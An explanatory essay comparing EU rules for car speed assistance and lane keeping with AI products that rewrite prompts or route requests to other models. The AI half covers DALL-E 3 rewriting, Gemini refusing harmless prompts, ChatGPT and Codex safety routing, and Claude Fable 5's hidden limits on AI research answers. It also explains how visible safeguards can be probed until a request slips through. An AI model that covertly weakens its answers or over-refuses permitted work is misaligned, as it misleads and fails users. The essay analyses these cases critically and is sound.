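The legislators expected speed assistance to make mistakes. A passage from the regulation's preamble, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, gives false warnings, bad weather and temporarily conflicting road markings as reasons to let drivers switch it off.

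### How speed assistance responds

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets manufacturers choose between a warning and speed control. The warning can be a flashing light with a sound, a flashing light with an accelerator pedal that vibrates or pushes back, or a pedal that pushes back without a light. Only speed control is strictly an automatic override, because a driver who hears a beep still gets the speed they asked for.

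The sound starts after six seconds if the car is just over the limit, and after three seconds if it is at least 30% over. It lasts at most five seconds, even if the driver keeps speeding. It can start again only after something changes, for instance if the car drops below the limit and exceeds it again, or detects a lower limit.

Even so, the sound irritates people who hardly speed. *Vanaf dit jaar houden nieuwe auto's je verplicht in de gaten* (2026), an article in the Dutch car magazine AutoWeek, complains that cars beep when the speedometer shows 1 km/h over the limit, although speedometers nearly always show more than the true speed. The rules let manufacturers add a tolerance of up to 3%, so a car could stay silent up to about 103 km/h in a 100 km/h zone. If AutoWeek is right, some manufacturers don't use this tolerance.

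Speed control cuts the engine's power, and in cars and vans it may also apply the brakes. It must start within 1.5 seconds of the car exceeding the limit, and the speed must settle at the limit or up to 5 km/h below it. The car must not decelerate at more than 3 m/s² (0.31 g). That ceiling is fairly high, since a car fails the American tests for false braking if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g of deceleration.

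To override speed control, the driver presses the accelerator harder or deeper. Manufacturers may not require drivers to floor the pedal, though a driver may choose that stricter setting. After an override, speed control stays suspended until the car returns to the limit, the driver has kept their foot off the pedal for more than six seconds, or the system reads a lower limit. These conditions are public, unlike Honda's answer to NHTSA about how drivers cancel its emergency braking.

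Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway and its system mistakenly applies the 80 km/h limit from a sign on a parallel road. If the car slows as hard as the rules permit and the driver presses the accelerator after 1.5 seconds, it will have lost 16 km/h. A driver behind with the same reaction time comes about 7 metres closer. That is harmless at a normal following distance, and a system that only cuts power would usually slow the car much more gently.

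A second misread sign could slow the car again, but the errors do not accumulate as they did with MCAS, because speed control works toward a fixed speed.

### What the accuracy test allows

Before approving a car, testers drive it for about 400 km on public roads. At least a quarter of the route must be in towns, a quarter on other ordinary roads and a quarter on motorways or similar roads, and at least 15% must be in the dark. The car must determine the correct speed limit for 90% of the total distance and for 80% of the distance on each kind of road.

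On a 100 km drive, a car that only just passes would therefore have the wrong limit for 10 km. Those 10 km need not be spread evenly. If the drive has 25 km in towns, 25 km on country roads and 50 km on a motorway, the car could be wrong for 5 km in the towns and 5 km on the country roads, and still pass if it made no mistakes on the motorway. At average speeds of 30, 80 and 120 km/h, the drive takes 94 minutes, and the limit is wrong for about 14 of them. An error of 10% by distance can therefore be an error of 15% by time, because cars spend longer on each kilometre in town.

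A requirement based on distance also does not limit how many mistakes the car makes. Suppose that the driver always drives at the true limit, and that half of the errors are too low:

| Length of each error | Errors in 100 km | False warnings in 100 km |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 km | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| 500 m | 20 | 10 |
| 200 m | 50 | 25 |

All of these cars pass with the same score, but few drivers would tolerate the last one. A limit on false warnings per 100 km would better reflect what drivers experience.

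In the other half of the errors, the car reads a limit that is too high and fails to intervene when it should. These errors don't irritate drivers, but they can mislead those who rely on the display. The manual must state that the driver remains responsible for obeying the real limit, so a driver who speeds because the displayed limit was wrong is still liable for the fine.

Cars may well perform worse in everyday driving than in the test. They have to meet the 90% requirement only when signs are undamaged, clean and in a standard position, and there is no fog, heavy rain or snow. They may also assume the most common conditions rather than account for limits that depend on the weather, the time of day or whether the car is towing a trailer.

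*Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026), an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, explains that combining a camera with a map reduces errors but does not guarantee a correct reading, because the system cannot always tell whether a sign applies to the car's own road or to one beside it. A truck's radar can make a similar error by placing a vehicle from the next lane in the truck's path.

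Maps also go out of date. Manufacturers must keep the system accurate for 14 years and provide map updates at least once a year, but the updates are free for only the first seven years. After that, some owners may decide not to pay, and their cars will keep applying old limits.

### When the car steers

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) requires a lane-keeping system to warn the driver at speeds from 65 to 130 km/h and to correct the car's path at speeds from 70 to 130 km/h, either by steering or by braking individual wheels. The system must warn the driver at both solid and dashed lines, but it has to correct the path only at solid ones.

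Drivers may legally cross a dashed line, and the Commission thought that current technology had particular trouble telling whether they meant to. If the system steered unnecessarily, drivers might turn it off and lose its benefit altogether. The developers of the F-16's ground collision system reasoned the same way. The drawback is that a driver who falls asleep and drifts across a dashed line may get only a warning.

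The required steering is meant for slow sideways drift. At up to 100 km/h, the system must keep a car drifting at 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second from putting its outer tyre more than 30 cm past the inner edge of the line. At higher speeds, this applies only to drifts of 0.2 to 0.3 metres per second. A car drifting at 0.5 metres per second covers those 30 cm in 0.6 seconds, so the system has little time to react. These requirements apply only on a straight, flat, dry road with clear markings, and not in fog or below 5 °C.

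The driver can override the steering by turning the wheel, which must never take more than 50 newtons, about the force needed to hold up a 5 kg weight. The pilots of Ethiopian 302 had to pull more than eight times as hard. The power steering must not cut out suddenly when the driver takes over, because that might make the car swerve.

Every correction switches on a light for at least a second, and the warnings grow with each repetition:

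| What happens | What the driver gets |
| --- | --- |
| A single short correction | A light |
| A correction that lasts more than 10 seconds | A light, then a sound until the correction ends |
| A second correction within three minutes, without any steering by the driver | A light and a sound |
| A third correction within three minutes, without any steering by the driver | A light and a sound that lasts at least 10 seconds longer than the last one |

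The lane keeping system sounds repeated warnings when it has made several corrections without the driver touching the wheel, because that driver is probably asleep or distracted. It does not repeat them if the driver is actively steering. The crew of flight 610 got no such warning when MCAS kept activating.

The lane-keeping system may suppress its steering when the driver seems to be leaving the lane on purpose. Manufacturers decide which signs of intention to use and must describe them to the testers, who check that a slow, unintended drift would not suppress the steering. The system may also suppress its steering while emergency braking, stability control or another steering function is acting. It may switch itself off in some situations, such as towing a trailer or driving off-road. A light then stays on, and the system switches back on when the situation ends.

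The steering tests check whether the car stays in its lane, whether the driver can overcome the steering and whether the warnings work. None measures how often the car steers when it shouldn't, although manufacturers are supposed to minimise this under the regulation. Roadworks are an obvious case to test. Temporary lines may lead across an old solid line, and following them correctly would look like drifting to the software. The American braking standard has only two tests for false braking, but the European lane-keeping rules have none for false steering.

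### How many drivers switch the systems off

Aladro (2026), in *La Unión Europea diseña un sistema para que los coches limiten la*, claims without citing a source that most drivers turn off the speed warning when they start the car. Rzeczpospolita's article about why drivers switch off speed assistance gives no figure for how many do.

The Commission should have much better evidence. Its 2021 rules require manufacturers to report the share of driving time or distance with speed assistance on, how often drivers keep to the displayed limit, and how long the system stays on before drivers switch it off. National authorities had to combine these figures and send them to the Commission in July 2024 and then at least every six months for two years.

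Manufacturers have to report the on and off figures separately for sounds, vibrating pedals, pedals that push back and speed control, so the data could settle an old argument about which of these drivers prefer. The European Transport Safety Council's *Intelligent Speed Assistance set for launch on all new EU vehicle types* calls speed control, which cuts engine power, the most effective and the most appreciated. If so, drivers should leave it on more than they leave the beep on, though people who buy cars with speed control may differ from other drivers in ways that skew the comparison.

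Crash records could eventually provide a second source. New cars must have an event data recorder that stores the state of the safety systems around the time of a collision, and the driver cannot turn it off. National authorities can use the data for accident research. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that speed assistance is off for 40% of all driving but in 60% of serious crashes. This would not prove that the system prevents crashes, because people who like to drive fast are more likely both to switch it off and to crash. To separate the effect of the system from that of the driver, researchers could look at cars that often misread speed limits, since careful drivers also have a reason to switch the system off in those cars.

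### Can speed assistance cut deaths by a fifth?

ETSC estimates that speed assistance that cuts engine power could reduce road deaths by 20%. In 2019, according to Rzeczpospolita, the group counted about 500 deaths a week on EU roads. That is about 26,000 a year, so a 20% reduction would save about 5,200 lives a year.

This is a forecast, and it looks optimistic. Rzeczpospolita also reports an estimate, cited by the Commission, that about 30% of fatal crashes involve speeding or driving too fast for the conditions. To cut total road deaths by 20%, speed assistance would have to prevent about two thirds of the deaths in those crashes. Some of the drivers involved were under the limit but going too fast for ice or fog, so the system would not have reacted, and others would have overridden it.

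However, investigators may not list speed as a factor when a car doing 56 km/h in a 50 km/h zone hits a pedestrian, even though driving at the limit might have saved the pedestrian. The European Commission made this argument when it explained the rules, saying that driving even slightly slower does a lot to avoid crashes or make them less severe. AutoWeek reports that, according to the EU, tests have shown that people drive more slowly with speed assistance.

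The bigger problem is that the 20% applies to a system few people have. ETSC says the EU allowed a weaker option after strong and sustained pressure from industry. AutoWeek has rarely seen even an accelerator that pushes back, so most new cars apparently just beep. In *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, ETSC called on manufacturers to go beyond the legal minimum.

Drivers who switch the system off reduce its benefit further, probably by more than their share of all drivers. Suppose that 40% of drivers always turn it off, but that they would have caused 70% of the deaths it could prevent. A 20% reduction in deaths would then shrink to 6%. These invented numbers exaggerate the effect if many drivers turn the system off because it misreads signs, not because they want to speed.

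### Does the reset help?

The reset makes most sense for temporary problems. A driver who turns off speed assistance in roadworks would easily forget to turn it back on, and without a reset it might stay off for years. Manufacturers may delay the reset until somebody opens the driver's door, so that a driver who restarts the engine without getting out doesn't have to switch the system off again.

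For drivers who never want the system, the reset only makes it more work to switch off. Suppose they are 40% of all drivers and drive as far, on average, as everyone else. If they could switch speed assistance off permanently, it would be off for 40% of the total distance driven. If they have to switch it off on every trip and do so only half the time, it is off for 20%. If switching it off becomes a habit and they forget only one time in 20, it is off for 38%, still slightly less than if they could switch it off permanently.

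But these percentages leave out the drawbacks of switching the system off by habit. Unlike a driver who reacts to a false warning, one who switches the system off before leaving the car park does not know whether it would have made any mistakes that day, so better cameras and maps will not persuade this driver to leave it on. The driver may also be searching through a menu while moving off.

Since July 2026, all new cars have also needed a camera-based system that warns distracted drivers. According to AutoWeek, it also turns back on at every start, and some versions beep when the driver glances at the navigation screen or over their shoulder. Turning off this system along with speed assistance and lane keeping takes at least four actions, which adds up to more than 4,000 a year for someone who makes three trips a day.

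The compromise therefore suits emergency braking better than speed warnings. Emergency braking should hardly ever act, so most drivers have no reason to go through the steps to turn it off, and they cannot turn it off by habitually silencing the speed warning. The reset protects emergency braking with little inconvenience to drivers. But if a speed warning sounds several times on an ordinary trip, drivers have a reason to switch it off every day.

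Manufacturers could give drivers less reason to switch off speed warnings without any change in the law. The rules allow a button that cancels a single warning but leaves the system on, and a setting that mutes the sound but keeps the flashing light. Either would let a driver deal with one misread sign without losing the system for the whole trip. Both features are optional, though, and some drivers would leave the sound off permanently if the car let them. Requiring the single-warning button might keep more systems on than making the off switch harder to reach.

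### Reports of a stricter system from 2030

In July 2026 newspapers reported that the EU was planning speed assistance that would be much harder for drivers to override. Aladro describes a system that would replace the beeps from 2030, cutting the car's power at the limit and ignoring the accelerator, except in emergencies and for overtaking. Officials were reportedly also looking at ways to stop drivers from switching the system off while driving. Petrík (2026), in *Pípanie bola len predohra*, is more cautious and writes only that the Commission is allegedly considering a new generation of speed assistance that could reduce engine power.

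Neither report is firm evidence of a decision. As of 2 August 2026, the regulation still guaranteed the off switch and the driver's ability to exceed the displayed limit. In October, Rzeczpospolita still described the driver as making the final decision. Parliament and the member states wrote these guarantees into the regulation itself, so the Commission would have to propose new legislation to remove them and could not just rewrite its technical rules.

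A compulsory limit would be consistent with ETSC's evidence-based preference for systems that cut power, but it would go further than ETSC's wording, since even the systems ETSC praises let the driver override them. It would also make sign-reading errors much more serious. Under today's rules, a car that wrongly applies a sign from a parallel road gives a false warning or slows until the driver presses the accelerator harder. If it ignored the pedal, it could stay at 80 km/h on a motorway where the traffic behind is doing 130. A 90% accuracy requirement is tolerable only because drivers can overrule the system in a second, and it would be far too weak if they couldn't.

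AutoWeek reports that manufacturers complain that safety requirements like these take up a huge part of their development budgets. It expects some slow-selling models to disappear because adding the new systems isn't worthwhile.

Two sources should provide better information about errors. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, moved its speed assistance tests in 2026 from closed tracks to real traffic, including roadworks and bad weather, according to Aladro. The legal test leaves out bad weather and covered signs, so these results should show more of the errors drivers encounter. The Commission must also report to Parliament and the member states by 7 July 2027 on how accurate speed assistance is in real driving, and may propose changes to the law at the same time.

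## AI products that rewrite prompts or switch models

A new car in Europe has to switch on a light whenever it steers itself back into its lane, but an AI product can change a user's request or pass it to a different model with no visible sign, because the answer looks like any other. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a Claude model designed to give weaker help with some kinds of AI research without telling the researchers. After an outcry, Anthropic ended the secrecy within about two days.

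### The path of a request

Between the question and the answer, a large AI product may have several steps:

1. The user types a request and perhaps selects a model.
2. The product adds other material, such as standing instructions, earlier messages, files and search results.
3. A rewriter, usually a language model itself, changes the wording.
4. A classifier, an AI system that sorts requests into categories, checks for dangerous or sensitive topics.
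5. A router sends the request to one of several models.
6. The model answers, and the product displays the answer.

The steps and their order vary by product. The user normally sees only the beginning and the end. In between, the company can change the request at step 3 or the model at step 5, and can also alter how the chosen model behaves for certain requests.

These changes are hard to notice. A disappointing answer may come from a vague question, a hard problem, chance (models often answer the same question differently each time) or an override. The pilots of flight 610 knew something was wrong when the nose dropped, but somebody who gets a fluent answer from a weaker model may have no reason to suspect anything, and can't see what the stronger model would have written.

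### Rewritten prompts in image generators

OpenAI disclosed that prompts for its image generator, DALL-E 3, were rewritten. OpenAI's *What’s new with DALL·E-3?* explains that GPT-4, one of the company's language models, rewrote every prompt from developers before the image model received it, because very detailed prompts produced better images. In the forum thread *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, a developer quoted OpenAI documentation that also gave safety as a reason and stated that developers could not turn the rewriting off. OpenAI suggested wording for developers who wanted fewer changes, but that wording went through the same rewriter, so it could not guarantee that a prompt would stay unchanged.

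The interface returned the rewritten prompt with the image, in a field called "revised_prompt", which made mistakes easy to trace. In another thread, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a developer described asking for OpenAI's logo on a green background. The rewriter replaced the company's name with "the concept of openness and artificial intelligence", and the result was a green coin with a dollar sign. If the developer had seen only the picture, they could easily have blamed the image model.

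Microsoft also rewrote all DALL-E 3 prompts by default on its Azure cloud service, and returned the new prompt. It did this partly to steer the model away from copyrighted characters, public figures and harmful content. The same prompt could be rewritten differently each time, so a developer testing a small change could not be sure that the change had caused the new result.

In a later description by Microsoft, the service rewrites the prompt first, and a separate content filter runs afterward. If the filter blocks a request, the service reports the problem's category and severity. With such a design, developers could in principle switch off the rewriter and keep the filter. They would lose the safety guidance the rewriter adds, so the filter would have to catch more by itself.

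In 2026, OpenAI's *Images* reference page for developers still listed the revised prompt as an optional field. The field goes to the developer, so someone who orders a logo from a design website learns about the rewriting only if the website shows them the revised prompt.

### The Gemini images of February 2024

In February 2024 Google's Gemini app produced historically inaccurate pictures of people and refused some harmless requests. Three weeks after the feature's launch, Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because users all over the world might ask for football players and not want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning did not allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated some innocuous prompts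 as sensitive.

Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people while it worked on the problem. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses were "completely unacceptable" (Michigan Public, 2024) and promised better testing and changes to how the company launched products.

Google's explanation of Gemini's image errors mentions only "tuning", so Gemini may not be an example of prompt rewriting. Tuning could mean training the model differently, adding instructions to the user's request, or both. Google did confirm that a general preference for variety overrode requests that called for something specific. A prompt rewriter could cause the same problem, since Microsoft lists more diverse images among the aims of its own. If Gemini had shown any changed prompt next to each picture, users could have seen immediately whether rewriting was the cause.

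People quickly noticed the Gemini errors because anyone could see that the pictures were wrong. It is much harder to recognise when a hidden preference has altered a text answer in the same way.

### How ChatGPT switched models in sensitive conversations

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router had failed for part of launch day, making GPT-5 seem much less capable. Users' opinions of the new model based on its answers that day therefore partly reflected the router's failure.

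Many of them also wanted the older GPT-4o back, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*. OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. By September, some people had therefore deliberately chosen GPT-4o, which made the next change more contentious.

On 2 September OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. It had seen people turn to ChatGPT at very difficult times, and wanted its models to respond better to signs of mental and emotional distress. Later that month, users of GPT-4o noticed a change in its responses. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced Turley's statement.

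According to Turley, the system might switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". It selected the model separately for each message, and any switch was temporary. The Decoder pointed out that this trigger was wider than "acute distress", the one OpenAI had first described. Many conversations are emotional without being dangerous, such as those about a divorce or a dead pet, so the wider trigger makes false interventions more likely.

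Turley added that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. This is weak notice, because people have to suspect a switch before they ask about it. The router also chooses a model for each message separately, so the question "which model are you?" may well go to the usual model even if a different one answered the message the user was concerned about. Turley did not mention any way to opt out in his statement.

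BusinessGhana reports that some experts and users welcomed the safety features, while others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children. A reply that encourages someone in a suicidal crisis could contribute to a death, whereas most unnecessary switches only change the tone of an answer. That is a good reason to set a low threshold for switching. But someone who chose a model because they find it easy to talk to would lose it in the conversations where this matters most to them, and might stop using the service.

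OpenAI then updated the default model itself. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the update, made on 3 October with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. OpenAI measured this itself, and the figure is for the updated model, not the router. Still, it suggests that OpenAI could protect many users without switching models. Users who choose an older model would still get the improvement only if OpenAI moved them to a newer one.

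### Rerouted requests in GPT-5.3-Codex

In early 2026 some programmers who had selected GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, complained that they were getting answers from an older one. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* confirms that automated classifiers checked for suspicious cybersecurity activity and sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in that field. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own safety rules.

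OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect very little traffic, but acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Programmers who searched their own company's software for weaknesses were clearly at risk of being flagged.

OpenAI started rerouting requests before the notices were ready. When the company explained the rerouting, only a test version of its command-line tool displayed a message if a request went to GPT-5.2, and OpenAI planned to add the message to its other programs within days. Until then, people using those programs could receive answers from a model they had not chosen without seeing a notice, although the model's name appeared in request logs in the developer interface.

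A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* wrote that "your choice is not really your choice". The user also suspected OpenAI of secretly testing different models on its customers, but gave no evidence. Such suspicion is hard to dispel once a company has switched models without telling everyone affected.

Users could report mistakes, and they could regain access by verifying their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Companies could apply for their whole team. OpenAI initially described the programme as a way for security professionals to keep working while the company adjusted its classifiers. At first, the checks applied to whole accounts, so one suspicious task could affect a user's later, unrelated work. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

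### Claude Fable 5 and the hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 included both a visible and a hidden override. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the visible one, which the company calls "fallback". If classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the product told the user.

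Requests about developing the most advanced language models received different treatment. According to the original system card, a 319-page safety document that Willison (2026) quotes, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but with limited effectiveness, and the limits would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic listed three methods:

| Method | What it changes |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt modification | The wording of the request before the model processes it |
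| Steering vectors | The model's internal calculations, by adding numbers that push its behaviour in a chosen direction |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | The model itself, by training a small part of it or a small addition to it |

Prompt modification rewrites the user's prompt, as DALL-E 3 does, but to make the answer worse instead of better. The other two methods don't change the text of the request, so displaying the final prompt would not have revealed them.

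Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If each of those organisations sent an average number of requests, the limits would have affected roughly 30% of their requests. AI developers probably use Claude far more than the average customer, so the true share was presumably lower. But the limits could still have regularly affected the few organisations they targeted.

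Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports a backlash from both researchers who already criticised Anthropic's closed policies and safety experts who usually agree with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, found it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, increasing its power over them.

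Within about two days Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did. It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what it blocks, so it has to be robust, which takes time (reproduced in Willison, 2026). By hiding the safeguard, Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, release the model sooner and interrupt fewer harmless requests. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

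The technical part of this argument is sound, because an attacker who is notified of every blocked attempt can keep changing the request until one gets through. But the same applies to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Anthropic had built visible safeguards for those before the launch. So hiding the limits was a way to save time, and users bore the consequences. A researcher whose experiment failed after Fable 5 had advised on it could not tell whether the idea was bad, the model had made an ordinary mistake, or Anthropic had deliberately weakened the advice. The many AI researchers whose requests the limits never affected faced the same doubt.

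Anthropic disclosed that the limits existed, unlike Boeing, which left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. But the disclosure was in a 319-page document that few users would read, and nothing showed users when the limits were active.

The reversal settled the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's complaint about power. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, keeps the restriction. The company worries about speeding up other developers who may build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, though it says it is uncertain how severe that risk is. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions altogether. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that, with the restriction made visible, users might see more false positives while the company refined the new classifiers.

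### How fallback works in late 2026

Several newer Claude models pass certain requests to another model, which depends on the topic. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, pass biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5 and requests about offensive hacking techniques to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes narrower rules for Opus 5, which passes on hacking requests but not biology ones.

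OpenAI's interface for developers no longer works like the early GPT-5.3-Codex system. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes errors and suspended access in place of a substitute model:

| | Response to a flagged request | What the user or developer learns | What they can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude apps | An older model answers, or Anthropic blocks the request | A notice, and the name of the model that answered | Edit the message, switch back, report a mistake, turn off automatic switching |
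| Claude's developer interface | A refusal, unless the developer has set up fallback | Usually the category of risk, and the name of the model that answered | Choose fallback models or change the request |
| OpenAI's developer interface | An error, or temporary loss of access after repeated suspicious activity | An error code | Appeal to support, or apply for trusted access |

OpenAI's penalty can affect people who did nothing suspicious. If a company's app does not give each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off the whole company. With identifiers, it can suspend only the one user, after a human review and warnings. Access normally returns after seven days.

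Users of the Claude apps can turn off the automatic change of model, but the classifiers stay on. If they flag a message, the conversation pauses, and the user can rewrite the message or send it to a less capable model. Unlike a European driver, who can get the speed they want by pressing the accelerator harder, the user can't insist that the original model answer the flagged message.

Users with legitimate reasons can apply for exemptions. Anthropic has a verification programme for defensive cybersecurity and another for life sciences organisations. The cybersecurity programme does not yet cover Opus 5.5.

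The cause of a fallback can be hard to find even with a notice, because the classifiers check everything the model reads. A file, a web page from a search or a note in the model's memory can trigger a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious. If the flagged text stays in the conversation, switching back to the original model may trigger another fallback.

Developers can also miss a model switch. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that after a fallback, the interface may send the rest of the conversation straight to the replacement model for about an hour. This avoids a request that the classifiers would probably reject again. Those later answers carry the replacement's name but not the marker that showed the original handover, so an app that checks only for the marker would wrongly attribute them to the original model.

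### Small error rates in long conversations

After a switch, the Claude apps stay on the replacement model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. ChatGPT's safety router in September 2025 returned to the usual model by itself. The difference matters more the longer the conversation gets. Suppose, with an invented rate, that a classifier wrongly flags one message in 1,000 and that the user never switches back:

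| Messages in the conversation | Chance of at least one false switch | Average share of answers from the weaker model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 500 | 39% | 21% |

If the product switched models only for the flagged message, the weaker model would write 0.1% of the answers, regardless of the conversation's length. With a false-flag rate *p* and *n* messages, the chance of at least one switch is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Real errors would be less evenly spread, because a conversation about network security contains many more suspicious-looking messages than one about cooking. Users who notice the label can switch back, so the notice is much more useful when a switch lasts beyond a single message.

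Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5 fell back in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes justified fallbacks, so it is not an error rate. As with emergency braking, if real attacks are rare enough, even an accurate classifier will flag more harmless requests than attacks.

Much of the early interruption was deliberate. Anthropic initially had Fable 5 hand over most biology and chemistry requests because it wanted to release the model quickly and could not yet separate the dangerous requests from the rest. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that it narrowed the rules in August, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. But when Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after a US government order had forced it to suspend access in June, it added a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

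A high share of unjustified flags is easier to accept when the replacement model gives a good answer. A student with a question about cell biology may not notice any difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5. But if a company has tested its software with one model, an unplanned switch can cause faults even when the replacement is nearly as capable, because it may format answers or handle unusual cases differently. Claude's developer interface therefore refuses flagged requests unless developers ask for fallback. That is a sensible default, since their programs can handle a clear refusal more easily than an unexpected substitute.

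In these documents, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives outsiders enough data to calculate how many flagged requests were harmless. The companies could ask qualified reviewers to check a random sample and publish the results by topic. A drop in fallbacks, such as the 85% drop in biology, means users are interrupted less often, but it does not measure how many dangerous requests now get through.

### Where the comparison with vehicles fails

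Most harm from these overrides happens more slowly than in an aircraft. The captain of Qantas 72 had no time to find the right switch before the nose dropped, whereas a ChatGPT user can usually reread an answer, ask again or consult someone else. The extra time helps only if the user knows there is something to check. A weakened answer about an experiment could waste months of work without causing an event that anyone would investigate. Some AI products now also act on their own, by changing files or running programs, which leaves less time to catch a mistake.

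It is also harder to tell afterwards whether an intervention was justified with these products. Video can show whether there was an obstacle in front of a braking car, but a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask the same question about a virus in the same words. Checking the person's identity can therefore help distinguish them when even a better classifier can't.

The biggest difference is that some AI safeguards have to work against a determined user. Stall protection is meant to keep the aircraft in the air, and pilots want that too, so keeping them ignorant of MCAS had no safety benefit. Someone trying to write malicious software wants the classifier to fail, and it would protect nobody if that person could switch it off with one click. Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before producing any answer, to make large-scale attacks on its safeguards more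 expensive. It does this only for categories where it measures few false positives, but a biologist whose harmless question is wrongly refused in one of those categories still pays.

AI companies can reasonably deny users a simple override for dangerous topics and keep a classifier's exact limits confidential, but they can do both without hiding that they intervened. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell users or developers when they block cybersecurity requests, even though the field attracts capable and motivated attackers.

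The argument for secrecy is even weaker for people in distress, who are not trying to defeat the safeguard. A notice might embarrass them or make them feel watched, so its wording would matter. But if every answer had a small label naming the model, whether or not the router had intervened, users could see that the model had changed without being told that a computer had judged them to be in crisis.
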